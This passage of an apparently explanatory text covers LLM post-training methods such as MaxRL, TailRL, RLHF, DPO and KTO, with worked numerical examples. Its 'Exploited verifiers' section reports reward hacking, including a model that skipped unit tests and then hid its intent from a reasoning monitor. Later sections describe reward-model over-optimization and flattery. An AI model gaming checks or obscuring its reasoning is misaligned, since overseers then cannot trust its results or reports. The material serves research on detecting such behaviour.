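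The largest tests used Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters and about 50,000 mathematics problems. On four benchmarks, MaxRL matched or beat GRPO with a single attempt per problem. With many attempts, it beat both GRPO and the original model in seven of eight comparisons. It needed 2.3 to 19.2 times fewer attempts than GRPO to reach the same chance of a correct answer. This saving helps only if a reliable verifier can pick out the correct attempt, and larger models may behave differently.

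### Does the choice of objective matter?

Davis and Recht had already found that methods of this kind maximize different increasing functions of the pass rate $p$. REINFORCE maximizes $p$. Rejection sampling that averages over the successes maximizes something close to $\log p$, or exactly $\log p$ if the developer keeps sampling until a fixed number of attempts succeed. Sampling this way takes an average of 100 attempts per success at a pass rate of 1%. GRPO approximately maximizes $2\arcsin\sqrt p$.

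Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of these functions to the plain pass rate. With only one question, all of them have the same best policy. With many questions and a flexible enough network, the best policy under each function always answers every question correctly. They compare the choice to choosing between two standard classification losses, neither of which is always better. They also doubt that maximizing the logarithm of the pass rate is maximum likelihood when a question has several correct responses, since no single response is the target.

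Tajwar and colleagues treat a correct final answer as the observed outcome and add up the probabilities of all the reasoning that leads to it. The total is $p$, the probability of a correct answer, so $\log p$ is an ordinary log-likelihood. But that doesn't mean a developer should want to maximize it.

The choice matters when a network can't solve every task reliably. Suppose one policy solves two tasks with pass rates of 90% and 10%, and another solves both with a pass rate of 40%. The first has the higher average pass rate (50% against 40%), but the second has the higher average log pass rate (−0.92 against −1.20). A user who gets one attempt at each task should prefer the first policy. With ten attempts and a good verifier, the first policy solves the harder task 65% of the time, while the second solves each task more than 99% of the time. The weights also affect how quickly a policy starts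 to improve on hard tasks, which probably explains much of MaxRL's advantage on ImageNet, where even the single-attempt score improved.

### From pass or fail to continuous rewards

MaxRL needs a reward of 0 or 1. In September 2026, some of the same researchers extended it to rewards anywhere between 0 and 1. Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, treat a continuous reward as a whole family of success labels, one for each threshold $\tau$ that an attempt might exceed. Expected reward is the average, over all thresholds, of the probability of exceeding them. Their method, TailRL, maximizes the average logarithm of that probability:

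$$J=\int_0^1\log\Pr(r>\tau)\,d\tau$$

To compute the update, TailRL divides one unit of credit at each threshold equally among the attempts that exceed it. Suppose three attempts have rewards of 0.2, 0.5 and 1.0. All three share the credit for thresholds up to 0.2 and get 0.2/3 = 0.067 each. The better two share the next 0.3 and get another 0.15 each. The best attempt gets the remaining 0.5. The totals are 0.067, 0.217 and 0.717, compared with 0.067, 0.167 and 0.333 when each reward is divided by three. If all the rewards are 0 or 1, the method reduces to MaxRL.

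In one test, a network had to draw a box around an object in a photograph, and the reward was the overlap with the correct box. TailRL did better with 16 attempts per image than GRPO and RLOO did with 1,024. When the researchers calculated the objective exactly instead of sampling, training on it matched or beat training on the correct coordinates. In another test, models had to click on the right part of a screenshot. TailRL and RLOO were about equally accurate with one attempt, but a 3-billion-parameter model trained with TailRL needed 8 attempts to match the RLOO model's result with 1,024.

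### Relabelling goals and conditioning on results

All of these methods get little or nothing from a task on which every attempt fails. Goal relabelling, which Andrychowicz and colleagues popularized in 2017 as hindsight experience replay, makes use of failures by changing the goal. Suppose an engineer tells a robot to put a cup on the left shelf, and it puts the cup on the right shelf. The attempt is still a good demonstration of putting a cup on the right shelf, so the engineer can change the instruction to match and train on the attempt with SFT.

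Response c in the running example, 125, can be relabelled in the same way. It is the wrong number of minutes for 2.5 hours but the right number for two hours and five minutes. Response d can't be reused, because nonsense doesn't answer any question. Relabelling therefore requires a way to tell which goal an attempt achieved, which is much easier for the position of a cup than for a failed mathematical proof. The new examples also cover only goals that the policy already reaches by accident. They help with the original goal only if the network generalizes to it.

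A return-conditioned policy keeps the original task and takes the return, the total reward of an attempt, as an additional input. The network learns to predict the actions in each attempt, given that attempt's return. After training, the user requests a high return. Decision Transformer (Chen et al., 2021) is the best-known version.

If the return is a success label, a perfectly trained network that receives a 1 will write a with probability 1/3 and b with probability 2/3, just like a policy trained on filtered successes. If it receives a 0, it will write c with probability 5/7 and d with probability 2/7. The failures don't improve the ideal response to a 1, although they may help a real network learn features that successes and failures share. If the requested return is higher than any in the data, there is no guarantee of how the network will behave, because it has never seen an example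 of such a return.

A developer who has examples of successful outcomes, but no labels for the policy's attempts, can train a classifier. The successes might be photographs of a cup on the correct shelf. The classifier learns to distinguish them from situations that the policy reaches, and its output then serves as a reward. With equal numbers of each, the best possible classifier outputs

$$C(s)=\frac{p_{\text{success}}(s)}{p_{\text{success}}(s)+p_{\text{policy}}(s)}$$

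A classifier can be trained to distinguish success examples from situations the policy reaches, with its output used as the reward. If a situation makes up 50% of the success examples and 10% of the policy's situations, and the classifier sees equal numbers of each, its output for that situation is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.1) = 0.83. As the policy improves, its situations come to resemble the successes and the output approaches 0.5. Ho and Ermon's imitation method uses the same principle but needs the expert's actions as well as the outcomes. Eysenbach, Levine and Salakhutdinov (2021) removed the separate reward by training a classifier to predict whether an action will eventually lead to success.

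### When a good result was luck

Filtering, relabelling and return conditioning all assume that good results come from good actions. The left lever violates this assumption because half of its pulls succeed by luck. A language model's own text determines its next situation, but its guesses can still be lucky. Suppose a policy answers half of its yes-or-no questions by reasoning that is always right, and guesses on the rest. Half of those guesses will be right, so a third of its successes will be guesses, as with the levers.

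With a success label and enough data, filtering can't make the policy worse on average. It multiplies the probability of each action by that action's success rate, so actions with above-average success rates become more common. Return conditioning can make the policy worse. Suppose a safe action always gives a return of 1, while a gamble gives 3 with probability 0.2 and otherwise 0. A policy that takes each action half the time averages 0.8. Every attempt in the data with a return of 3 is a gamble, so a policy conditioned on a return of 3 always gambles and averages only 0.6.

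Ordinary reinforcement learning avoids this problem because it averages the gamble's wins and losses. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022) keep the supervised form by grouping similar trajectories and conditioning on each group's average return, so the gamble has a target of 0.6 instead of 3. Relabelled goals need the same care, because a ball that bounced into a basket isn't a good demonstration of how to throw it there.

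### No successes to learn from

Training on success labels can't reinforce a correct response that the policy never samples, and Davis and Recht point out that this limit applies to every version of these algorithms. MaxRL's larger weights don't help, because it skips any task without a successful response.

The share of tasks with at least one success in the group of attempts is more useful than the average pass rate, which can hide the problem. If this share is low and stays flat while the average rises, the policy isn't learning to solve new tasks. In Tajwar and colleagues' experiments, the share was higher with MaxRL than with GRPO and stayed higher as training continued.

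Partial credit doesn't always solve the problem. Ramasubramanian and colleagues trained policies on mazes, giving some reward for getting close to the goal and full reward only for a shortest path. The initial policies found a shortest path in 0.01% to 1% of attempts. At 0.01%, only about one in 600 groups of 16 attempts contains a shortest path. GRPO and RLOO didn't reliably improve the weakest initial policies, but TailRL did. Tajwar and colleagues first trained their own maze policy briefly on demonstrations.

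### Exploited verifiers

A policy can also learn to pass the check without doing the task. If the verifier for the 2.5-hours question searches the response for "150", a response that lists every whole number up to 1,000 would pass.

Training can quickly make such a trick common. Suppose that on a set of hard tasks, honest attempts pass 5% of the time, while the trick always passes but the policy tries it only once in 1,000 attempts. Each round of filtering and fitting multiplies the odds of the trick by 20. If honest attempts don't improve in the meantime, the trick accounts for 2% of attempts after one round, 29% after two and 89% after three. Methods that give extra weight to rare successes may be especially vulnerable. If the policy can't solve a task, every recorded success on it is a verifier error, and MaxRL gives those few errors a large weight.

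*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) describes a reasoning model in training on coding tasks where unit tests decided the reward. The model learned to end the program before all the tests had run, and to raise an exception that made the testing software skip them. A monitor model that read its reasoning caught far more of this cheating than one that saw only its actions. But when the researchers made the first monitor's verdict part of the reward, the model learned to keep cheating while hiding its intentions.

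The code test in Ramasubramanian and colleagues' paper shows a milder version, in which the check worked as written. The task was to rewrite a slow C++ program to run faster. An incorrect program earned 0 and a correct one earned a reward equal to its speedup, so copying the original reliably earned 1. At the start, 74.4% of the attempts were incorrect, 23.5% were correct but no faster, and 2.1% were correct and faster. After training with GRPO or RLOO, more than 98% of the attempts passed every test, because the policies had learned to copy the input. The best of 1,024 attempts ran at 0.98 and 0.96 times the original speed, respectively. TailRL passed fewer tests, so a developer who looked only at the share of correct programs would have rejected it, but its best attempts were on average 7.7 times as fast as the original.

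In that experiment, the policies' responses also became much less varied as the pass rate rose, and extra attempts stopped helping. Neither sign is conclusive, since a policy that has mastered a task can show both. A better test is to have a person, or a second verifier that played no part in training, check a random sample of the responses that passed. If the training pass rate keeps rising while the share that passes this check falls, the policy is probably exploiting the verifier.

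## Training on preference pairs

Some tasks have no program to check the result and no expert to demonstrate them. It's hard to show a simulated one-legged robot how to do a backflip, but most people can watch two attempts and say which came closer.

### Fitting a reward model and then optimizing it

Under the Bradley-Terry model, a judge prefers response $y^+$ to response $y^-$ with probability $\sigma(r(y^+)-r(y^-))$, taking the judge's rationality as 1. Fitting a reward model means minimizing the negative log-likelihood of the judges' choices:

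$$L(r)=-\sum_{i}\log\sigma\big(r(x_i,y_i^+)-r(x_i,y_i^-)\big)$$

Here $x_i$ is the prompt. Minimizing this loss is ordinary classification, with a pair as the input and the judge's choice as the target. If judges prefer a to b in 73 of 100 comparisons, the loss is lowest when a's reward is ln(73/27) = 0.99 higher than b's. If judges prefer a in all 100, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so something other than the loss has to keep the rewards finite.

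Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, made this work with deep networks. Earlier researchers had learned from comparisons mainly on small problems, often with hand-coded features. Three processes ran at the same time:

1. The policy acted and learned by reinforcement learning from the reward model's scores.
2. The system picked pairs of clips, one to two seconds long, from the policy's behaviour and sent them to a person.
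3. The reward model trained on all the comparisons collected so far.

The reward model included a 10% chance that a judge answered at random. This keeps the predicted probability of any answer at 5% or higher, so no single judgement can add more than 3 to the loss. Without it, one mistaken judgement about clips whose rewards differ by 10 would add 10.

Contractors took three to five seconds per comparison. With 700 comparisons, the policies nearly matched reinforcement learning on the true reward in eight simulated robotics tasks. About 900 comparisons, made in under an hour, were enough to teach the backflip. Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each, were mixed. The policy never got past the first level of Qbert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In the racing game Enduro, it beat a policy trained with the same algorithm on the real score, because the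 judges rewarded any progress towards passing other cars.

For language models, developers usually start from a model trained with SFT, sample two responses to each prompt and ask judges which is better. They fit a reward model to the answers and then use reinforcement learning to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference policy, normally the SFT model, and $\beta$ now stands for the strength of the penalty rather than the judge's rationality. The penalty keeps the policy close to the responses on which the reward model is accurate.

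### Deriving DPO

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that a developer can pursue this objective without a separate reward model. For a single prompt, define

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_{y}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of this policy:

$$r(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}+\beta\log Z$$

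Substituting this into the penalized objective gives $\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The first term doesn't depend on the policy, and the divergence is zero only when $\pi=\pi^*$ and positive otherwise, so $\pi^*$ maximizes the objective.

Suppose the rewards of a, b, c and d in the 2.5-hours example are 2, 1, 0 and 0, and $\beta$ is 1. Multiplying the policy's probabilities by $e^2$, $e$, 1 and 1 and adding the products gives $Z=1.98$. Dividing each product by $Z$ gives the new probabilities, 0.373, 0.274, 0.252 and 0.101. $Z$ is easy to compute for four responses, but for a language model it is a sum over every possible response, which nobody can compute.

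A comparison doesn't require $Z$, because both responses answer the same prompt:

$$r(y^+)-r(y^-)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y^+)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y^-)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-)}+\beta\log Z-\beta\log Z$$

The last two terms cancel. In the example, the logarithm of 0.373/0.10 is 1.32 and that of 0.274/0.20 is 0.32, and their difference is the true reward gap of 1. Putting this expression into the Bradley-Terry likelihood, with the policy in training in place of $\pi^*$, gives the DPO loss:

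$$L_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^+)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^-)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-)}\right)$$

This is the reward model's loss with the policy's log-ratio as an implicit reward, $\hat r$. Matching losses don't guarantee matching policies, as a later section discusses. The gradient raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected response, both with weight $\beta\,\sigma(\hat r(y^-)-\hat r(y^+))$. The $\sigma$ factor is 0.5 at the start and falls to 0.12 when the preferred response's implicit reward is 2 higher than the rejected response's. Rafailov and colleagues report that the language model could degenerate when they left this factor out.

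In the 2023 paper that introduced direct preference optimization (DPO), GPT-4 judged DPO's summaries of Reddit posts better than human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. On news articles, which neither policy had trained on, the rates were 36% for DPO and 26% for PPO. These results were good evidence that DPO works, but weak evidence that it beats reinforcement learning in general, because the models had at most 6 billion parameters.

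### When the preferred response becomes less likely

The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios. A policy that assigns probability 0.40 to response a and 0.10 to response b therefore has the same loss as one that assigns them 0.04 and 0.01. The second policy writes something else 95% of the time, and the pair contains no information about what those other responses are.

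An update on this pair can lower the probability of a, because responses in a real network share parameters. If each response had its own adjustable score, the update would always raise it. Suppose the network's only adjustable parameter is its weight on brevity. The rambling response b and the nonsense d score 0 on brevity, a scores 1, and c, a bare "125", scores 2. Since a is briefer than b, the loss falls as the weight grows. The table shows the effect of raising the weight from 0 to 1, with $\beta=1$.

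| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| DPO loss on the pair | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| Probability of a (preferred) | 0.100 | 0.062 |
| Probability of b (rejected) | 0.200 | 0.046 |
| Probability of c (wrong) | 0.500 | 0.846 |
| Pass rate | 30% | 11% |

Researchers call this likelihood displacement. The loss can still fall when it happens, so tracking the log-probability of the preferred responses as well as the gap helps detect it. Yan, Schwing and Wang (2026), in *Boosting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Randomly Selected Few-Shot Guidance*, mention the related criticisms that the rejected response dominates the DPO loss and that training often fails to reverse a policy's existing ranking of a pair.

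### Do judges compare rewards or decisions?

Christiano and colleagues assumed that judges compare the total reward within each clip. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that this is often wrong. For example, if a robot loses 1 point for every step until it reaches a goal, a clip of two steps towards the goal and a clip of two steps away both total −2. The assumption implies that judges will be indifferent, but most people would presumably choose the first clip.

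Knox and colleagues propose that judges compare regret, the expected reward that a clip's decisions gave up relative to the best possible decisions:

$$\text{regret}=\sum_t\big[V^*(s_t)-Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big]$$

$V^*(s)$ is the expected total reward from situation $s$ under the best policy, and $Q^*(s,a)$ is the same quantity if the robot takes action $a$ first. Steps towards the goal have no regret. Each step away has a regret of 2, because it loses a point and the step needed to undo it loses another. The second clip therefore has a regret of 4, as in a similar example in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023). The regret model predicts that judges choose the first clip with probability σ(4), or 98%.

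The models also differ in how they account for luck. Someone who buys a lottery ticket and wins has a high total reward but made a bad decision. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge by the reward or by the decision, depending on their training and how the question is asked. Their model also assumes that people recognize good decisions, which is less likely in a field they don't know well.

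In a grid world, regret predicted people's choices better than total reward did, and the reward functions learned with it led to better policies. The grid world had no randomness, so the experiment doesn't settle how people treat luck. Knox and colleagues also prove that unlimited comparisons based on regret identify a reward function with the same set of best policies as the true one. Comparisons based on total reward can fail to identify such a function if judges make no errors, if attempts can vary in length, or if clips last a single step.

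The dispute hardly matters for a chatbot that answers one question at a time. The two models agree when both attempts start from the same situation, run to the end and involve no chance in the environment. Two complete responses to one prompt meet all three conditions, while short clips of a robot usually fail at least one.

Suppose judges prefer the clip with less regret, but a developer fits a reward model as if they preferred the clip with more total reward. The reward fitted to each step is then the optimal advantage, $Q^*-V^*$. If the environment is deterministic, this equals the true reward plus the potential shaping from the cup example, so the best policy stays the same. But comparisons between clips of equal length can't determine a constant added to every step's reward, because it changes both totals equally. If the fitted constant is positive, a policy can collect more reward by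 never finishing the task.

### Contrastive preference learning

The regret view also leads to a way of training policies for tasks with many steps. Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, start from the objective that adds an entropy bonus of strength $\alpha$ to the reward. Under its best policy, the optimal advantage of an action is $\alpha\log\pi^*(a\mid s)$. They put this into the regret model in place of the advantage, so the probability of a preference depends only on the policy:

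$$P(\text{clip}^+\text{ preferred})=\frac{\exp\sum_{+}\gamma^t\alpha\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\exp\sum_{+}\gamma^t\alpha\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)+\exp\sum_{-}\gamma^t\alpha\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

With $\alpha=\gamma=1$, each exponential is the product of the policy's probabilities for the actions in a clip. If these probabilities are 0.5 and 0.8 in the preferred clip and 0.5 and 0.1 in the rejected clip, the products are 0.40 and 0.05, and the predicted probability of the preference is 0.40/0.45 ≈ 89%. Training raises this probability by adjusting the policy directly, without a reward model or reinforcement learning. If the objective instead penalizes distance from a reference policy, $\log\pi$ becomes $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, and when the clips are complete responses to the same prompt, the loss is the DPO loss.

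Hejna and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons from judges who follow the regret model lead to the best policy. With limited data, many policies fit equally well, including some that favour actions absent from the data, so the practical version adds a conservative regularizer. In 2023, this version matched reinforcement learning methods at moving objects with a simulated robot arm from camera images, and it ran 1.6 times faster with a quarter of the parameters. With denser preference data, it beat them on five of six tasks. Later work such as *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) draws on the method.

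### Judges who disagree with each other

The total-reward and regret models both assume that all the comparisons reflect a single standard. Suppose a third of the judges rank three responses a, b, c, another third rank them b, c, a, and the rest rank them c, a, b. Each judge is consistent, but two-thirds prefer a to b, two-thirds prefer b to c, and two-thirds prefer c to a. The best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three responses the same reward, so it predicts an even split on every pair.

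Wang and colleagues' two competing learners would look for a policy that no rival beats more than half the time. Rafailov and colleagues call such a policy a von Neumann winner. In this example, that policy gives each response a third of the time. A policy that always gave the same response would lose two-thirds of its comparisons with some rival.

Pooling can also mislead when preferences aren't circular. If 60% of judges prefer a short answer and 40% a long one, the fitted reward gap is ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41, whether everyone slightly prefers short answers or two groups firmly disagree. With $\beta=0.1$, at the low end of what Yan and colleagues describe as standard for DPO, the best policy multiplies the odds of the short answer by $1.5^{10}$, or about 58. A policy that started with even odds would then give the short answer 98% of the time, and the 40% who prefer the long one would almost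 never get it.

### Turning success labels into pairs

Ranking every success above every failure converts success labels into preference pairs. Two successes and six failures give 2 × 6 = 12 pairs, but these aren't 12 independent judgements because they come from only eight labels. The conversion leaves out the other 16 possible pairs, which are one pair of successes and 15 pairs of failures. It also loses the pass rate, since one success in eight attempts and seven successes in eight both give seven pairs.

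The choice of failure matters too. For the mathematics problems in GSM8K, *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) pairs a random correct solution with the highest-scoring incorrect one. In the 2.5-hours example, the incorrect solution would be c, which is a plausible mistake, rather than d, which is nonsense.

GRPO performs a similar conversion implicitly, as *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) shows. Suppose $m$ of $K$ attempts succeed and $n$ fail. The average reward is $m/K$ and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{mn}/K$, so each success has an advantage of $\sqrt{n/m}$ and each failure one of $-\sqrt{m/n}$. Multiplying these by the gradients and averaging gives

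$$\frac{\sqrt{mn}}{K}\left(\bar g^{+}-\bar g^{-}\right)$$

where $\bar g^+$ and $\bar g^-$ are the average log-probability gradients of the successes and the failures. Their difference is the average over all success-failure pairs, and DPO's gradient is also a weighted sum of such differences. The paper therefore calls the two methods equivalent up to positive weights.

This equivalence is weak because different weights on the same pairs can move the policy in opposite directions. Suppose one pair pushes a parameter up by 1 and another pushes it down by 1. Weights of 2 and 1 raise the parameter, while weights of 1 and 2 lower it. DPO's weight on a pair also shrinks as the policy learns to separate it, whereas GRPO gives a pair with one success and one failure a weight of 1/2 however well the policy separates them. The derivation also leaves out the clipping that GRPO uses to limit each update.

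According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the paper "It Takes Two" found that GRPO with two attempts per prompt matched or beat GRPO with 16 on most reasoning benchmarks. The guide's explanation is that two-attempt GRPO is approximately online DPO, meaning DPO on pairs sampled from the current policy. A simpler reason may be that splitting the same number of attempts into smaller groups barely lowers the chance that some group contains both a success and a failure. At a pass rate of 10%, a group of 16 contains both 81% of the time, and at least one of eight groups of two contains both 80% of the time.

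If all the attempts in a group succeed or all fail, $mn$ is zero and so is the update. Yan and colleagues note that some methods keep sampling failed groups until an attempt succeeds, which can triple the computation. When every attempt succeeds, the policy may still have much to learn about clarity, but only a judge who prefers one attempt to another can supply that information.

### Learning from unpaired labels

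Kahneman-Tversky optimization, which *KTO* (2024) introduced, uses the implicit reward from DPO but needs only a good or bad label for each response. It is named after the psychologists whose prospect theory holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. The loss for one response is

$$\lambda-\lambda\,\sigma\big(\beta(\hat r-z)\big)\ \text{if good},\qquad \lambda-\lambda\,\sigma\big(\beta(z-\hat r)\big)\ \text{if bad}$$

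where $\hat r$ is now the log-ratio $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ and $\lambda$ is a weight that can differ between good and bad responses. As *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility* (2024) explains, the reference point $z$ is the policy's average KL divergence from the reference policy over all the prompts. The reward-or-punish signal in Jeon and colleagues' framework similarly compares an attempt with an expectation.

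KTO can learn from eight failures on the same prompt, because it doesn't need a success to pair them with. It also works well when one label is much more common than the other, according to *MR-Align* (2025), which uses it to make reasoning models more factual. The curve is nearly flat when $\hat r$ is far from $z$, so an example that the policy strongly contradicts has little effect. This limits the harm from wrong labels, but it also means the policy learns little from examples that are correct but difficult.

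The method does not compare responses to the same prompt. All prompts share one reference point, so a success on an easy question counts as much as a success on a hard one. *KTO* reported results as good as or better than preference-based methods, but concluded that no single loss is best in every setting.

Yan and colleagues instead build preference pairs from demonstrations, treating 128 expert solutions as preferred and the policy's own attempts as rejected. Some of those attempts are correct, so they set $\beta$ separately for correct attempts, failures on problems the policy sometimes solves, and failures on problems it never solves. This relaxes SPIN's assumption that the expert's response is always better.

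### Which pairs to compare

Generating responses is usually much cheaper than having people judge them. Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, therefore suggest generating many responses and choosing a few pairs to label. They prove that, under regularity assumptions and with enough data, the shortfall of a DPO policy on the penalized objective is proportional to

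$$\frac{1}{n}\operatorname{tr}\!\left(I\,\Sigma^{\dagger}\right)$$

Here $n$ is the number of labelled pairs, $\Sigma$ measures how much those pairs reveal about each direction in parameter space, $\Sigma^\dagger$ is its generalized inverse, and $I$ measures how strongly each direction affects the policy. A matching lower bound holds for any method that uses the same pairs.

With one score per response, the shortfall is a sum over pairs of responses. Each term is the product of the policy's probabilities for the two responses and the variance of their estimated reward gap. Suppose a developer can collect 60 comparisons among a, b, c and d, and comparing two responses $k$ times gives a variance of $1/k$. Comparing a with each of the others 20 times gives a shortfall of 0.09 × 0.05 + 0.24 × 0.10 = 0.0285. The variance is 0.10 for the gaps among the others because the developer can estimate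 them only through a. Comparing c with each of the others 20 times instead gives 0.0205, because the policy writes c most often. Comparing all six pairs ten times each reduces the shortfall further, to 0.0165.

The exact calculation requires the best policy, which is unknown in advance, so Han and colleagues substitute the reference policy. In simulations this worked almost as well as using the best policy itself, while concentrating on the policy's most likely responses did poorly. They also fine-tuned GPT-2-large on film reviews with 175 labelled pairs, and a 2.8-billion-parameter model on at least half of a dataset of 160,800 dialogue comparisons. Their selections beat arbitrary ones in both cases, though these are old, small models.

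Another common practice is best-of-$N$ sampling, in which a developer samples $N$ responses, marks the best as preferred and rejects another one. Pukdee and colleagues derive what a reward model learns from such data if the judge is always right and the rejected response is an independent sample. Apart from a constant, the learned reward is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability that a response is the best of $N$ to the probability of drawing it in a single sample.

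| Response | True reward | Ordinary probability | Probability of being best of four | Learned reward, N = 2 | Learned reward, N = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 3 | 0.10 | 0.344 | 0.64 | 1.24 |
| b | 2 | 0.20 | 0.416 | 0.47 | 0.73 |
| c | 1 | 0.50 | 0.239 | −0.11 | −0.74 |
| d | 0 | 0.20 | 0.002 | −1.61 | −4.83 |

The learned rewards rank the responses correctly, but the sizes of the gaps between them come from the sampling. The true rewards are evenly spaced, yet with $N=4$ the learned gap between c and d is eight times the gap between a and b. A developer who treats these numbers as measures of quality will overstate how much worse nonsense is than a plausible mistake. In practice the rejected response comes from the same batch, so no finite reward function minimizes the loss unless the developer limits the scores. The result approaches the table's pattern as $N$ grows.

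A larger $N$ widens the gaps, which makes the order easier to learn, but almost every comparison then involves a top response, so the reward model learns little about middle-ranked ones. On prompts from the UltraFeedback dataset, 2,048 pairs with $N=16$ gave the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs with $N=2$, but required twice as many generated responses. Pukdee and colleagues recommend a large $N$ when labels are scarce and a small one when they are plentiful.

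That advice depends on how much human effort a label takes. A knockout tournament needs $N-1$ comparisons to find the best of $N$ responses, which is 15 for $N=16$. The paper's estimate of about $\log_2 N$ comparisons, or four, is actually the number of rounds. A large $N$ therefore saves human effort only if a judge can spot the best response quickly, as with images.

The quality of the sampled responses also matters. Pukdee and colleagues sampled more low-scoring responses to teach a reward model to separate harmful answers from acceptable ones, and the model's accuracy rose. They measured only the reward model's accuracy, so it's unclear how much the resulting policies would improve.

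### Over-optimized reward models

A reward model is reliable only for attempts like those that judges compared, but training the policy on its scores leads to new kinds of attempts. Christiano and colleagues tested a reward model trained only on comparisons collected at the start of training. In Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, producing extremely long rallies. Stanford's course slides *Learning Rewards* describe the same weakness in classifiers that recognize success, and recommend updating the classifier on the policy's new attempts. The equivalent for preferences is to keep collecting comparisons as the policy changes.

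The same thing can happen without further training, when a developer samples many responses and keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose one response in 1,000 is useless but exploits an error in the reward model and gets the top score. The developer will end up with such a response 1.6% of the time when sampling 16 responses, and 63% of the time when sampling 1,000. Pukdee and colleagues cite studies from 2023 and 2025 in which sampling a very large number of responses made the output worse. The typical sign is a reward model score that keeps rising while fresh human judgements stop improving or get worse. DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but Rafailov and colleagues saw a slight decline in performance during training on dialogue and wondered whether it had the same cause.

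Long-winded and flattering responses often have a different cause. Real judges may favour longer answers or ones that agree with the user, as the judges in an earlier example favoured tidy writing, and the reward model then fits their preferences correctly. If they choose such answers 60% of the time when quality is equal, the odds of that kind of answer again rise about 58-fold with $\beta=0.1$.

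Automated judges have such biases too. Rafailov and colleagues found that GPT-4 favored longer, more repetitive summaries than people did. This bias was enough to reverse the ranking of two training methods. People preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time, but GPT-4 chose DPO's only 47% of the time. When the prompt also asked which summary was more concise, GPT-4 chose DPO's 54% of the time.

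A developer can check for length bias by calculating win rates separately for pairs of similar length. They can check for flattery by asking the policy the same factual question twice, with the user stating opposite opinions, and seeing whether the answer changes.

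## Writing all three signals as one update rule

Demonstrations, preference pairs and success labels each have their own loss, but all of these losses train a policy by making some responses more likely and others less likely. Lv, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training*, put this into a single formula, the Unified Policy Gradient Estimator. For one response $y$, the update is

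$$g(y)=M(y)\times\frac{1}{q(y)}\times A(y)\times\nabla\pi(y)$$

### The four parts

The gradient $\nabla\pi(y)$ is the direction in which the probability of $y$ rises fastest, and it's the same in every method. The advantage $A(y)$ determines whether the update raises or lowers that probability, and how strongly. The mask $M(y)$ is 0 if the policy has already moved too far on this response, and 1 otherwise. The denominator $q(y)$ is usually a probability. Lv and colleagues call it the reference policy, though it needn't be the policy at the start of training.

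In reinforcement learning, dividing by $q$ adjusts for how often each response appears. The example policy generates b twice as often as a, so a batch contains about twice as many copies of b. Dividing by 0.20 for b and 0.10 for a corrects this imbalance.

| Method | Source of responses | Denominator | Advantage | Mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Expert | Current policy | Always 1 | None |
| REINFORCE | Current policy | Current policy | +1 or −1 | None |
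| PPO | Slightly older policy | That older policy | Estimated with a learned value function | Clipping |
| GRPO | Slightly older policy | That older policy | Reward minus the group's average, divided by its standard deviation | Clipping |

PPO and GRPO make several updates on one batch, so the policy soon differs from the one that wrote the responses. Suppose the clipping limit is 20% and the probability of a has risen 30% since sampling, from 0.10 to 0.13. If a has a positive advantage, the mask is 0 and a has no further effect on the update. For REINFORCE, labels of +1 and −1 give exactly twice the expected update of labels of 1 and 0.

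Lv and colleagues describe the choice of parts as a trade-off between noise and systematic error. REINFORCE is right on average but noisy. Clipping reduces the noise but adds some systematic error. Some methods apply reinforcement learning updates to demonstrations whose original probabilities are unknown by setting $q$ to 1, which is stable but adds more error.

The formula comes from an objective that combines reward with imitation:

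$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]-\mu\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{demo}}\,\|\,\pi)$$

Here $\pi_{\text{demo}}$ is the distribution of demonstrations and $\mu$ is the weight on imitating them. The gradient of the reward term is the REINFORCE update, and the gradient of the KL term is $\mu$ times the SFT update. Both fit into a single advantage:

$$A(y)=r(y)+\mu\,\frac{\pi_{\text{demo}}(y)}{\pi(y)}$$

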